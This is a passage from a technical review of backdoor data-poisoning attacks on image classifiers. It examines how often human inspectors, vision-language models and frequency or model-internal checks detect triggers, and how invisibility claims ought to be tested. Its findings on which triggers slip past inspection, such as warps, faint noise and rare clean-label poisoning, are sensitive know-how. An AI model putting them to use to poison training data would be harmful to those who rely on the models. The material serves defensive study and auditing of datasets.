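When only the label was wrong, the inspectors removed 91.67% of the poisoned images. This figure comes from three people and one dataset, and matches 275 correct answers out of 300. When only the image had changed, they did little better than chance. Discarding 9.13% of the images at random would have missed about 91% of the poisoned ones. Inspection would have reduced the share of poisoned images in the dataset from 10% to about 9.5%, or to 1.3% for attacks that also changed the label.

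The image-only result is worse than earlier tests would suggest. The students Liu and colleagues tested noticed backdoor noise 70% to 80% of the time. Three of the five attacks in the image-only test were versions of the Narcissus noise. The plain version changed pixel values by up to 16 levels out of 255, and at that strength its PSNR on CIFAR-10 was a poor 24.2 dB. Yet the inspectors caught fewer than 24% of the Narcissus images on average, even assuming they caught nothing from the other two attacks.

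The two studies used different noise and different tasks. The students judged 20 images at a time and had nothing else to check. The professionals each reviewed 1,000 images, 90% of them clean, and also had to check the labels. Detection rates from short questionnaires may therefore overestimate how much people would detect in a long inspection.

### Wrong labels

The ten attacks that changed both image and label included a plain patch, a reflection, the *WaNet* warp and several kinds of faint noise. On average, inspectors missed these images about as often as images with a wrong label and no trigger. Inspectors therefore probably noticed most of the ones they caught because of the wrong label, and the triggers made little difference to detection.

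No image metric measures whether an auditor would notice a poisoned example, because image metrics ignore labels. A warped stop sign has the same PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS whether it is labeled "stop" or "speed limit", but an inspector is far more likely to flag it if the label is "speed limit". Similarity scores are therefore most relevant to clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct. In other attacks, the wrong label may be easier to notice than the change to the image.

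Most human tests of triggers leave out the labels. Liu and colleagues re-created ten backdoor settings that poison training data, eight of which normally use wrong labels, but the students who judged the pictures did not see the labels. The detection rates are a fair guide to what people see in a picture, but they probably understate how often an auditor who could also see its label would reject the same picture in a training set.

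Some wrong labels are easier to notice than others. In CIFAR-10, a frog labelled "truck" is obvious, but a blurry cat labelled "dog" may not be. Zeng and colleagues tested only randomly changed labels, reasoning that people judge one image at a time and would find deliberate swaps equally hard to spot, which seems doubtful for this dataset.

An auditor who finds a wrong label may still miss the backdoor. Datasets contain accidental labelling mistakes, so the auditor may delete a mislabelled stop sign without suspecting an attack. Deleting it removes that poisoned image, but the auditor then has no reason to search for others like it.

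### An audit with numbers

Suppose that a dataset has 50,000 images and 0.3% of them, or 150, are poisoned. An auditor picks 500 images at random, has some clean examples for comparison, and judges only the pictures. On average the sample contains 1.5 poisoned images. The chance that it contains at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.003)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.78.

So there is a 22% chance that the auditor never has a poisoned image to look at, however good their eyesight. The chance of flagging at least one also depends on the detection rate d:

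1 − (1 − 0.003 × d)⁵⁰⁰.

Students who were given clean examples detected the *WaNet* warp 17.8% of the time. At that value of d, an auditor would have a 23% chance of flagging at least one poisoned image. The same students flagged 12.5% of clean images, so the auditor would also raise about 62 false alarms. For a patch that people detect 99% of the time, the auditor would flag about 1.5 poisoned images on average, along with the same 62 clean ones.

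The table adds two cases based on the professional inspectors, who saw the labels and had a false-alarm rate of 9.13%.

| | Warp, no label | Obvious patch, no label | Changed image, wrong label | Changed image, correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 17.8% | 99% | 89.2% | at most 14% |
| Poisoned images flagged, on average | 0.27 | 1.5 | 1.3 | at most 0.21 |
| Chance of flagging at least one | 23% | 77% | 74% | at most 19% |
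| Clean images flagged | 62 | 62 | 46 | 46 |

If inspectors caught mislabelled warped images at the average rate for mislabelled attacks, showing them the label would raise the chance of catching one from 23% to 74%, even though the warp stayed the same.

An auditor can flag a poisoned image without realising that the dataset is poisoned. An auditor of a clean dataset would also flag about 62 images, and by chance that number could easily be 55 or 70. One or two extra flags would not stand out in the total, so the auditor has to look at the flagged images again and work out what is wrong with each. This is much easier for a patch, because a sharp black-and-white square looks different from the blur and odd cropping that make people suspicious of clean images. With the warp, only about one flagged image in 230 is poisoned, and nothing obvious separates it from the rest.

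Inspecting more images makes the auditor more likely to flag a poisoned one, but it also produces more false alarms. For a 95% chance of flagging at least one poisoned image, the auditor would need to inspect about 1,000 images if the trigger was the patch and about 5,600 if it was the warp. The audit for the warp would produce about 700 false alarms.

The result also depends heavily on the poisoning rate. Zeng and colleagues mention a published clean-label attack that works at a rate of 0.05%. At that rate the dataset would have 25 poisoned images, and a sample of 500 would have only a 22% chance of including one.

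### The hours it takes

The students with clean examples took a median of 66 seconds to judge 20 images. At that speed, checking the sample of 500 would take about 28 minutes, and checking the whole dataset would take about 46 hours, more than a normal working week. In the whole dataset, the auditor would flag about 27 of the 150 warped images, or nearly all of the patched ones, along with some 6,200 clean images that would need a second look.

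The estimate is probably low. It uses a median, so it leaves out the effect of the slowest questionnaires, and it assumes the auditor takes no breaks. The students also had little reason to be careful.

At the same pace, reviewing the 1.35 million images in ImageNet would take about 1,240 hours. Reviewing the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, a widely used model, would take about 370,000 hours, or more than 180 years of full-time work for one person.

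### People miss what they rarely see

Research on visual search suggests that an auditor would detect triggers less often than the viewers in the tests did, because people tend to miss targets that seldom appear. The calculation so far assumes that the two detection rates are the same.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on professionals screening for breast cancer. Over nine months, they added 100 X-ray cases, half with visible cancers, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists. Cancer normally appears in about 0.3% of screening cases, the same rate as the poisoned images in the audit above, and the added cases raised it only to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15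 cancers missed in the clinic.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the share of cases with cancer. But they argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, since radiologists should have tried harder when they thought real patients depended on them.

The main explanation in this field is a change in caution. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with one in which they appeared about half the time. People were much less ready to report a target when targets were rare, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their sensitivity did not reliably change. (Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high.)

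This matters for trigger tests in which half of the images are manipulated. The d′ from such a test may be a reasonable guide to an audit, but the detection rate probably is not. Suppose an auditor has the same d′ as the students but is more cautious, flagging 5% of clean images instead of 12.5%. Detection falls from 17.8% to about 8% for the warp and from 62% to about 43% for an average attack, but hardly changes for the patch, at about 97%. In the audit of 500 images, the chance of flagging a warped image drops from 23% to about 11%, although false alarms also fall, from 62 to 25.

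It is less certain that dataset auditors would become more cautious. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies where people learned after each answer whether they were right than in studies without this feedback, which auditors almost never get. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments without feedback in which the effect disappeared or reversed, with people broadening their idea of a target as clear examples became rarer. An auditor who has seen nothing suspicious for an hour might likewise start to flag photographs that are merely blurred.

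Other evidence suggests that rare targets are still harder to find without feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls without telling them whether their answers were right. People missed the T more often when it appeared in 10% of the displays than when it appeared in 50%. The researchers regularly asked participants whether their minds had wandered, and most of their analyses attributed the extra misses mainly to mind wandering. Mind wandering would be a problem for a dataset auditor too, and a more cautious cutoff would not describe it well, since a distracted person can miss even an easily visible patch.

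In most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues collected, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, and few conditions went below 1%. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, covers rarer targets, using data from a mobile game in which players search luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

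Those players were also looking for more common illegal items. An auditor may be in a similar position, because duplicates, damaged files and labelling mistakes can be far more common than triggers. After a day of finding such faults, an auditor could overlook an unfamiliar one.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven remedies, including slower answers and searching in pairs. It reports that only inserting short runs of frequent targets with feedback raised the detection of rare targets, and that false alarms rose too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* also calls the effect particularly stubborn.

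A dataset owner could follow Evans and colleagues by mixing images with known alterations into the audit to measure what share of them the auditor catches under real working conditions. The result would apply only to triggers that resemble the inserted ones, so an auditor who caught every test patch might still miss a warp.

### What helps an auditor

The audit above treats each image separately, but in many attacks the poisoned images all carry the label of one target class. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so 150 poisoned images would make up 3% of the target class but only 0.3% of the whole dataset.

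Viewing one class at a time therefore brings the poisoned images together. A sheet of 100 randomly chosen images has a 4% chance of containing at least two of them, compared with about 80% for a sheet of 100 images from the target class. One odd square in a corner may look like file damage, but a second one in the same corner looks deliberate. Sorting by class also makes wrong labels easier to see, since three birds stand out on a page of aeroplanes.

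This works less well for attacks that use every class as a target, because the poisoned images are spread across all the sheets. Repetition is also a weaker cue if the trigger looks different in each image, as in some newer attacks, or is an ordinary object such as a pair of sunglasses.

Xiang and colleagues point out that a simple check of pixel values can find a pattern repeated in the same place, without anyone looking at the pictures. A person can also look for the pattern by averaging all the images in a class. If a corner square raises pixel values by 0.8 in 3% of the images, it raises the average there by 0.024, or about 6 levels out of 255. The average of thousands of different photographs is usually a smooth blur, so even a faint square with sharp edges may be visible.

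Enlarging images makes small patches and fine grain easier to see, but fewer images fit on the screen. A monitor with 1,920 × 1,080 pixels can show 1,980 CIFAR-10 images at their original size, or 120 at four times the width. At the larger size, the 50,000 training images fill 417 screens. An auditor could scan small images for repeated patches and wrong labels first, then enlarge a sample to look for fainter changes.

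Raising the contrast can reveal faint noise. If software triples every difference from mid-grey, noise of 8 levels grows to 24 in the middle of the brightness range and is much easier to see against a plain sky. The same adjustment strengthens camera noise and compression marks in clean images, so it will probably also increase false alarms. It does little to reveal a warp, which moves edges rather than adding a faint pattern. None of the human tests described so far measured how much contrast adjustment improves detection.

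Access to the originals helps an auditor most, as the students' results showed, especially when a change looks natural on its own, as the Instagram filter does. Even a partial older copy of a dataset is useful, because a change in any image would be a reason to examine the rest.

### Does anyone look?

Papers on backdoors often assume that somebody might inspect the training images, without evidence of how often this happens. Liu and colleagues, for example, describe administrators who manually examine the data, but do not report how real dataset owners work. Zeng and colleagues argue that researchers have traditionally treated human inspection as the last line of defence, but this describes researchers' expectations and doesn't establish how common inspection is.

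The way datasets are labelled gives some indirect evidence. People labelled ImageNet by hand, so they looked at its pictures at least once. If labelling happens after an attacker has added images, it works as a partial audit, because a labeller will label a stop sign as a stop sign whatever the attacker wanted. Clean-label attacks would pass unless the trigger looked odd, and a labeller choosing a class has little reason to look for faint grain.

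Inspecting every image in a collection of web images by eye would take so many hours that it is implausible. A team might still inspect samples, but it would face the same problem as in the worked audit, with a much larger dataset and possibly a lower poisoning rate.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

Vision-language models, which can answer written questions about a picture, could inspect far more images than people can. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them on 100 images from each of three datasets: PubFig and LFW, which contain photographs of faces, and CIFAR-10. Between 10% and 17% of the images were poisoned, with patches or added make-up. The researchers asked each model to look for suspicious details and gave it examples, including stickers, unnatural cosmetics, inserted accessories and grainy textures.

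The table gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate. (The paper counts a clean image that a model passes as a "true positive", so its own table has the terms the other way round.)

| Model | PubFig | LFW | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 80% / 13% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 39% | 100% / 27% | 100% / 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% / 48% | 100% / 7% | 0% / 0% |
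| o4-mini-high | 100% / 1% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 2% |
| Majority of the five | 100% / 6% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 2% |

Two of the five models did almost perfectly, while another labelled every poisoned CIFAR-10 image as clean. One model's result is therefore weak evidence of how another would perform, and newer models have since superseded all five.

The perfect scores are also uncertain because the samples were small. CIFAR-10 and PubFig had only ten poisoned images each, and finding all ten is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69%. Finding no false alarms among 90 clean images is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4%. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 150 of them poisoned (0.3%), even the majority vote's 2.2% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,100 false alarms, though this is far fewer than the 6,200 from human viewers.

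Wahida and colleagues turned the models' written answers into verdicts by hand. Five models judging 300 images gave 1,500 answers, so the test did not save much human work. A larger audit would need the models to answer in a form that a program can sort.

People can often see patches and conspicuous make-up too, so these results don't show how well the models would find a faint warp or a colour shift. *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt their ability to do so. It examined the image encoders of such models, which turn a picture into numbers for the language model to use. The researchers changed the contrast of 50 photographs in steps. People began to notice the change at about level 6 and could see it clearly at level 20. For one encoder, though, the output at level 20 was almost as similar to the output for the original photograph as the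 output at level 5 was. A language model might still make use of small differences in the encoder's output, so this result doesn't prove that the model would miss the change.

People and models also find different changes difficult. *DistortBench* (2026) asked both to name the distortion in a picture, across 27 types. People recognised over-smoothing 83.3% of the time, while the models averaged 26.2%. People did badly on some other changes, scoring 37.5% on white noise and 25.0% on colours that were too strong. Naming a distortion is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so these figures are not detection rates for triggers. They do suggest that an auditor should test a model on the particular kind of change in question, even if the model has found every patch.

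## Does a trigger that is hard to see also leave little trace elsewhere?

Software that checks a dataset or a model can examine the fine patterns in an image file, the numbers that a trained classifier computes for each image, or the classifier's weights, which are the values that training adjusts. The available studies found no relation between better PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS scores and smaller traces of the trigger in these places. Such a relation would have made the scores useful for judging how noticeable a trigger is to software as well as to viewers.

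### Fine patterns in the image

Software can describe a picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The strengths of these patterns make up the picture's frequency spectrum. Brightness in photographs mostly changes gradually, so the broad patterns are strong and the finest are weak. A small addition to a fine pattern can therefore change the spectrum a lot while hardly changing the picture.

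Making the pixels of a 32×32 grey photograph alternately 2 levels lighter and 2 levels darker, like a faint chessboard, gives a mean squared error of 4 and a PSNR of 42.1 dB. A viewer would probably see nothing at normal size. In the frequency spectrum, the whole change falls on the component for the finest pattern and adds 2 × 32 = 64 to its strength, raising it from 20 to 84, for example.

Brightening every pixel by 2 levels gives exactly the same PSNR, but it adds 64 to a value for average brightness that was already 128 × 32 = 4,096, an increase of only 1.6%. PSNR depends on the total size of a change, not on how much of each pattern the photograph already contained.

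Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, found this effect in real triggers. They trained one classifier to recognise altered CIFAR-10 images from their spectra and another to recognise them from their pixels. The training images had general alterations such as random blocks, noise and shadows, but none of the triggers used in the test. One test trigger, taken from Li and colleagues (2019), was faint noise that they call invisible. The spectrum classifier flagged 99.99% of the images with this noise, and the pixel classifier flagged 56.46%. The two classifiers had similar false-alarm rates of about 2.3% and 1.8%, respectively, calculated from the published accuracies.

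The spectrum classifier flagged 90.5% of images with a plain white square, whose sharp edges also contain fine patterns. The noise was therefore easier to detect in the spectrum than the square, although any viewer would notice the square first. The pixel classifier caught only 1.4% of the squares, so software can miss a trigger that people easily see.

Unlike PSNR, a spectrum check does not need the original image, because the spectrum can be compared with those of ordinary photographs. The trace varies between triggers, though, and Zeng and colleagues also report that some triggers lack it. FTrojan has a high PSNR, but *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023), which proposes a rival trigger, describes it as still visible in the spectrum. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026), a simple frequency test had a balanced accuracy of 58.7% to 86.9%, depending on the trigger, compared with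 50% for guessing.

### Traces inside the trained model

Tajalli and colleagues compared image scores with traces inside the model. They used 76 configurations of their ten attacks, each a combination of attack, dataset and poisoning rate, all with the same type of classifier. They sorted their metrics into three groups:

- **Image metrics** measure how much the trigger changes the picture. They include PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the Lp distances.
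- **Feature metrics** use the list of numbers that the classifier computes for an image just before it chooses a class. The trace is large if images with the trigger form a separate clump from clean ones. One of these metrics, the silhouette score, is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is an image's average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other group. It is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for mixed ones.
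- **Weight metrics** look for channels, the separate pattern detectors in each layer, that carry the backdoor. They estimate how strongly a channel can amplify its input and how much its response changes when the trigger appears.

The researchers reversed the scales of metrics where needed so that a higher value always meant a larger trace, then calculated rank correlations between pairs of metrics. The table gives the average correlations within each dataset and with all 76 configurations pooled. The 95% intervals are for the pooled values.

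| Metrics compared | Within datasets | Pooled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with image | +0.69 | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Feature with feature | +0.61 | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Weight with weight | +0.50 | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Feature with weight | +0.42 | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |
| Image with feature | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Image with weight | −0.28 | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |

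Image metrics barely predict how large a trace a trigger leaves in the model's features, and triggers that change the image less tend, if anything, to leave larger traces in its weights. If fainter triggers left smaller traces in the model, the last two rows would be clearly positive.

The next table shows the average size of each attack's traces as a percentile among the configurations on the same dataset, where 0 is the smallest.

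| Attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BppAttack (fewer shades) | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DFBA (patch, edited model) | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| WaNet (warp) | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| BadNets (patch) | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Grond (faint noise) | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Adap-Patch (several patches) | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Blend (second picture) | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Adap-Blend (second picture) | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
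| DFST (restyling) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Narcissus (strong noise) | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

BppAttack changes the image least, but its traces inside the model are about as large as those of the plain patch. Narcissus changes the image most and leaves fairly small traces in both features and weights.

The mismatch arises partly because the traces depend on what the model learns, while the image scores do not. For BppAttack on Imagenette, one weight metric, which measures how much channel responses change when the trigger appears, was 59.2 with 5% of the training images poisoned and 0.39 with 0.3%. The attack had failed at the lower rate, with a success rate of 1%, so the model had learned almost no backdoor.

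The attacks' order by feature trace also depends on the type of classifier. The order was similar in another network of the same general kind (a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73), but much less so in a vision transformer, which has a different design (0.35). The triggers' image scores would be the same for all three classifiers.

Failed attacks do not explain the lack of a relation. When Tajalli and colleagues kept only the 61 configurations with an attack success rate of at least 60%, the pooled correlation between image and feature metrics stayed at −0.11, and the correlation between image and weight metrics went from −0.24 to −0.32.

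### Ten attacks, not 76

The 76 configurations provide much less evidence than 76 independent ones would. Eight of them, for example, use the *WaNet* warp with the same code on four datasets at two poisoning rates. To account for this, the researchers drew ten attacks at random from their list, with repeats allowed, kept every configuration of each attack drawn, and recalculated the correlations. They did this 2,000 times to get the intervals in the first table.

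Both intervals for image metrics against internal traces include zero, so the study does not firmly establish that fainter triggers leave larger traces in the weights. The interval for weights would have excluded zero if the researchers had treated the configurations as independent. But the upper ends of the intervals, 0.24 for features and 0.07 for weights, make it unlikely that a good image score usually means a small trace.

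Averaging the metrics for each attack gives a stronger negative relation. Across the ten rows of the second table, the rank correlation is −0.31 between image and features and −0.75 between image and weights (rough 95% interval −0.94 to −0.23). These ten attacks are not a random sample of possible triggers, so some of the pattern reflects the choice of attacks. Grond was designed to leave a small trace in the weights, and DFBA writes its backdoor into a single channel per layer.

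Part of the negative correlation may come from how one of the weight metrics, TUP, is calculated. For each channel, TUP divides the backdoored model's response to the trigger by a clean model's response, then multiplies the result by the channel's estimated amplification. The division keeps a large image change from looking like a large backdoor, but it can also give a strong trigger a lower score than a faint one. For example, if the backdoored model's response is 8 for both triggers, while the clean model's is 1 for the faint trigger and 4 for the strong one, the ratio is 8 for the faint trigger and only 2 for the strong one. This effect could account for some of TUP's correlation with L1 (interval −0.80 to −0.47), which is one of the few clear relations between image and weight metrics.

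Random variation, by contrast, pulls correlations towards zero. When the researchers trained four of the attacks five times each, the channel amplification rankings from different runs were almost unrelated. Such noise could hide a true relation with image scores. But the internal metrics are not all noise, because the feature and weight metrics agree with each other to some extent.

An inspector might also miss a trace that is large in this study, because nearly all the internal metrics require the trigger or a list of the poisoned images, which an inspector usually doesn't have. The estimate of channel amplification is the only one that requires just the model's weights.

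### A visible patch with a small trace

*Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (November 2025) followed traces during training instead of measuring them at the end. It used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At several stages of training, it estimated the mutual information between the classifier's last hidden layer and the input image, and between that layer and the classifier's prediction, separately for each class.

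Their "stealth score" is the average gap between the attacker's target class and the other classes:

score = average of |information in target class − mean information in other classes|.

The average covers both kinds of information, the chosen stages of training, and three sets of images from the target class (clean, poisoned, and the two combined). A low score means the target class developed much like the others, so the backdoor left little trace by this measure.

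With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the visible *BadNets* patch scored 0.28, the warp 0.40 and a blended picture 0.44. FTrojan, with a PSNR above 40 dB and an SSIM of about 1.00, scored 0.55, the worst score of the six attacks. The researchers suggest that a model learns a fixed, conspicuous patch easily while retaining most of what it has learned about the rest of the picture.

Almost all of the difference between the patch's score and FTrojan's comes from the half that measures information about the prediction. The patch's gap there was 0.17 and FTrojan's was 0.68, while their gaps in information about the image were nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.42. Weighting the two halves differently could change the size of the patch's lead or the order of other attacks.

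The patch also did not always have the best (lowest) score. Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack scored slightly lower when the researchers poisoned fewer images, and also on house numbers, though it poisoned a different share of the data from the other attacks. Reducing the poisoning rate from 10% to 1% raised the patch's score from 0.28 to 0.48, a larger change than the difference between the patch and the warp at 10%. FTrojan appears only in the 10% comparison on CIFAR-10.

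The researchers proposed the score themselves and did not test whether attacks with lower scores are harder for software to find. The result is a counterexample to the idea that a faint trigger must leave a faint trace, but it is weak evidence that visible patches are generally stealthier.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found something similar with a different measure. They split a backdoored model's final features into those that supported correct answers and the rest, then measured the model's error (cross-entropy loss) using only the rest. The error was 0.26 for the patch, 2.34 for the warp and 2.80 for BppAttack, although all three attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time. Xu and colleagues concluded that the patch's backdoor features are less prominent. But a ten-class model that gave every class equal probability would have an error of 2.30, so the warp's error might only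 reflect how little information the remaining features carried.

These results conflict with the feature metrics of Tajalli and colleagues, which scored the patch's trace higher than the warp's (0.70 against 0.56). The studies measured different things, so all of them may be right. Saying that a trigger leaves "a small trace inside the model" is too vague unless the measure is specified, and an image-similarity score cannot replace any of these measures.

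A PSNR of 40 dB or an SSIM of 0.99 therefore shows only that an image differs little from its original by that metric. The attack may still leave substantial traces in the poisoned dataset or the trained model.

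## How should a claim of invisibility be tested?

Each of the three claims that "invisible" can stand for needs its own test.

| Claim | What viewers see | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot be told from the original | The original and two copies, one with the trigger | Which copy differs from the original? |
| It looks natural | Single images, half of them clean, without the originals | Has someone altered this image? |
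| An inspector would not flag it | A labelled sample from a dataset with very few poisoned images | Which images look wrong, and is the dataset poisoned? |

In the side-by-side test, viewers must choose one of the two copies, so their caution doesn't affect the result. Letting viewers switch between the images in the same place on the screen makes the test stricter, because even a slight change shows up as a flicker. A dataset owner who has both files could make the same comparison.

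To test a claim that an image looks natural, researchers should show each viewer only one version of each photograph. Nguyen and Tran's test did not do this. Researchers can arrange it by showing half the viewers one set of photographs with the trigger and a second set clean, then swapping the sets for the other half. Fazlija and colleagues instead drew each viewer's 50 altered and 50 untouched images at random from a large pool, so viewers saw both versions of about one photograph on average.

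They also compare altered images with untouched ones from the same dataset. ImageNet includes old, low-resolution pictures with uneven lighting, and viewers may find some of those suspicious too, so an altered image passes if it looks no odder than the untouched ones.

An audit test takes far more work, because poisoned images have to be rare. If 0.3% of the images are poisoned, an inspector who checks 1,000 images sees about three poisoned ones. Collecting 300 decisions about poisoned images would take 100 inspectors and 100,000 judgements, or about 92 hours at the pace of the students in *Hide and Seek*. A second group should audit a clean dataset under the same conditions, to show how many inspectors suspect poisoning when there is none.

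### A sound study of whether a trigger looks natural

Suppose a team wants to show that a warp on 32×32 photographs looks natural.

The team must first check that the viewers can do the task and are trying. Fazlija and colleagues asked candidates to read five colour-vision plates and to pick out the altered image in at least five of six pairs. In their first experiment, 17 of the 128 people invited failed the colour test, although all had said they were not colour-blind. Across the experiments, many who failed this test had not chosen "I don't see a digit" when that was the right answer, which suggests that some were inattentive.

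The main task included six more checks: three badly distorted photographs and three images with a written instruction to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. In a trigger study, images with an obvious patch could replace the distorted photographs. If viewers spot nearly every patch but few of the warps, boredom is unlikely to explain the missed warps. A few patched images are enough, since viewers who see many may start looking only for squares. The team should set the exclusion rule in advance and base it only on these checks, so that nobody can exclude a viewer for spotting too many warps.

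The size of the image on the screen should be stated as an angle, because its size in pixels doesn't determine how large it looks. *ColorVideoVDP* gives the conversion as

pixels per degree = π / (360 × arctan(0.5 × W / (R × D))),

where W is the width of the screen, R is its horizontal resolution in pixels, D is the viewing distance in the same unit as W, and the arctangent is in radians. A screen 53 centimetres wide with 1,920 pixels across has about 38 pixels per degree from 60 centimetres away. A 32×32 image enlarged four times is then 3.4 degrees wide. From twice the distance it is only 1.7 degrees wide.

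The team can fix the viewing distance in a laboratory but mostly cannot online. Fazlija and colleagues excluded people on phones and tablets, but their viewers' screens still differed in resolution. Screen brightness may matter less than distance. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), a study of video quality, tested how well metrics predict the change in people's ratings when viewing distance or screen brightness changes. Most metrics had low errors for brightness, probably because brightness affected the ratings less than distance did.

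Viewers should have unlimited time, as an auditor would, and the team should record how long they take. Fazlija and colleagues recommend that future studies exclude people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image, or who give the same answer 11 or more times in a row. The students in *Hide and Seek* typically took not much longer than 2.5 seconds per image.

The team could run the test both with and without clean examples from the dataset, to cover two of the conditions that Liu and colleagues tested. When examples are shown, they should stay on the screen throughout.

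The test of each trigger also needs its own clean images, because a convincing alteration makes viewers doubt genuine photographs. In four of Fazlija and colleagues' six experiments, untouched photographs had average ratings between 0.92 and 1.03 on the scale from −2 to +2. In the other two, which tested the attacks AdvPP and ACA, the averages were 0.59 and 0.72, and viewers took about 23 minutes instead of 18 or 19. A team that measured false alarms only once and applied the result to every trigger would miss this effect.

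The test should report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate, and d′ with an interval that accounts for the same viewers and images appearing in more than one trial. The team can estimate this interval by repeatedly resampling both viewers and images at random and recalculating d′ each time. Tajalli and colleagues used the same approach but resampled whole attacks.

### Why "no better than chance" is not enough

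A test that finds no significant difference from guessing may just have been too small. In the one-in-five task, where the fooling rate from guessing is 80%, the 95% margin for 200 independent answers is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.055,

or about 5.5 percentage points. An observed fooling rate of 80% is therefore compatible with a true rate of 74.5%, at which viewers find the manipulated image about a quarter more often than guessers do.

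A non-significant result does not prove that a trigger is invisible, because a small study can easily miss a faint one. For example, a trigger with a d′ of 0.2 lowers the true fooling rate to 75%, but about 90% of studies with 50 independent answers would find no significant difference from guessing. With 200 answers, about 60% of studies would miss the difference, and with 4,000, almost none would.

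*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* describes its average fooling rate of 80.2% as "statistically indistinguishable from random guessing" and concludes that the triggers are effectively imperceptible, but it reports no confidence interval for the test. With 20 viewers and 200 groups per dataset, the margin of error would be 1.2 points if all 4,000 answers were independent. If viewers and groups each accounted for 10% of the variance, it would be 5.9 points, slightly wider than for 200 independent answers. The data rule out a conspicuous trigger, but not necessarily a faintly visible one.

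### Testing for equivalence

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers decide in advance the largest difference from clean images, or from guessing, that would be too small to matter. They assume that the true difference is larger than this limit, and claim equivalence only if the data rule that out in both directions. With the usual 5% threshold for each direction, the whole 90% confidence interval must lie within the limits.

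Accuracy either above or below chance is evidence against a claim that viewers cannot tell two images apart. People who choose the wrong image far more often than they would by guessing can see a difference but have misunderstood which image is which. If the claim is that a trigger looks natural, only detection above chance counts against it.

Fazlija and colleagues used this method with a limit of 0.2 rating points. They chose the limit by simulating 50 million subsets of participants for each of their first three attacks and seeing how much the average rating of untouched photographs varied. This shows which differences could be due to the choice of viewers, but not which would matter to an auditor, so a trigger study might do better to base its limit on the audit. With a d′ of 0.2, an auditor who flags 5% of clean images would flag about 7% of triggered ones. A team that considers this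 harmless could set its limit at that d′, which in groups of five corresponds to a fooling rate 5 points below chance.

A trigger rarely passes such a test in a small study. With limits of 75% and 85% and 200 independent answers, it would pass only if viewers got exactly 160 wrong, which would happen just 7% of the time even if everyone was guessing. For a 90% chance of passing, the study would need about 700 independent answers, or about 4,300 with limits of 78% and 82%.

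Answers from the same viewer or about the same group of images tend to be correlated, so the team should recruit many viewers and give each of them few images. If viewers and image groups each account for 10% of the variance, 100 people who each judge a separate set of 20 groups provide about as much precision as 110 people who all judge the same 200 groups, with 2,000 answers instead of 22,000.

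Failing an equivalence test does not prove that people can see the trigger, because the study may just be imprecise. A trigger can also pass even if it is visible in some images. Suppose that 5% of the poisoned images are obvious to everyone and people can only guess at the rest. The fooling rate is then 0.95 × 80% = 76%, which is within the limit, so a study with more than about 5,000 independent answers would usually pass the trigger. The team should therefore also report how often viewers caught each image.

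The main objection to this testing is cost. Fazlija and colleagues put the cost at about £215 per attack for 50 usable participants, including payments to people who failed the checks. That is little compared with the work of developing an attack. An audit test would cost much more, but a team that can't afford one can leave out the claim about inspectors.

### Could a better metric replace the viewers?

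Several alternatives address known faults of PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. All of those below except the last two still need the original image.

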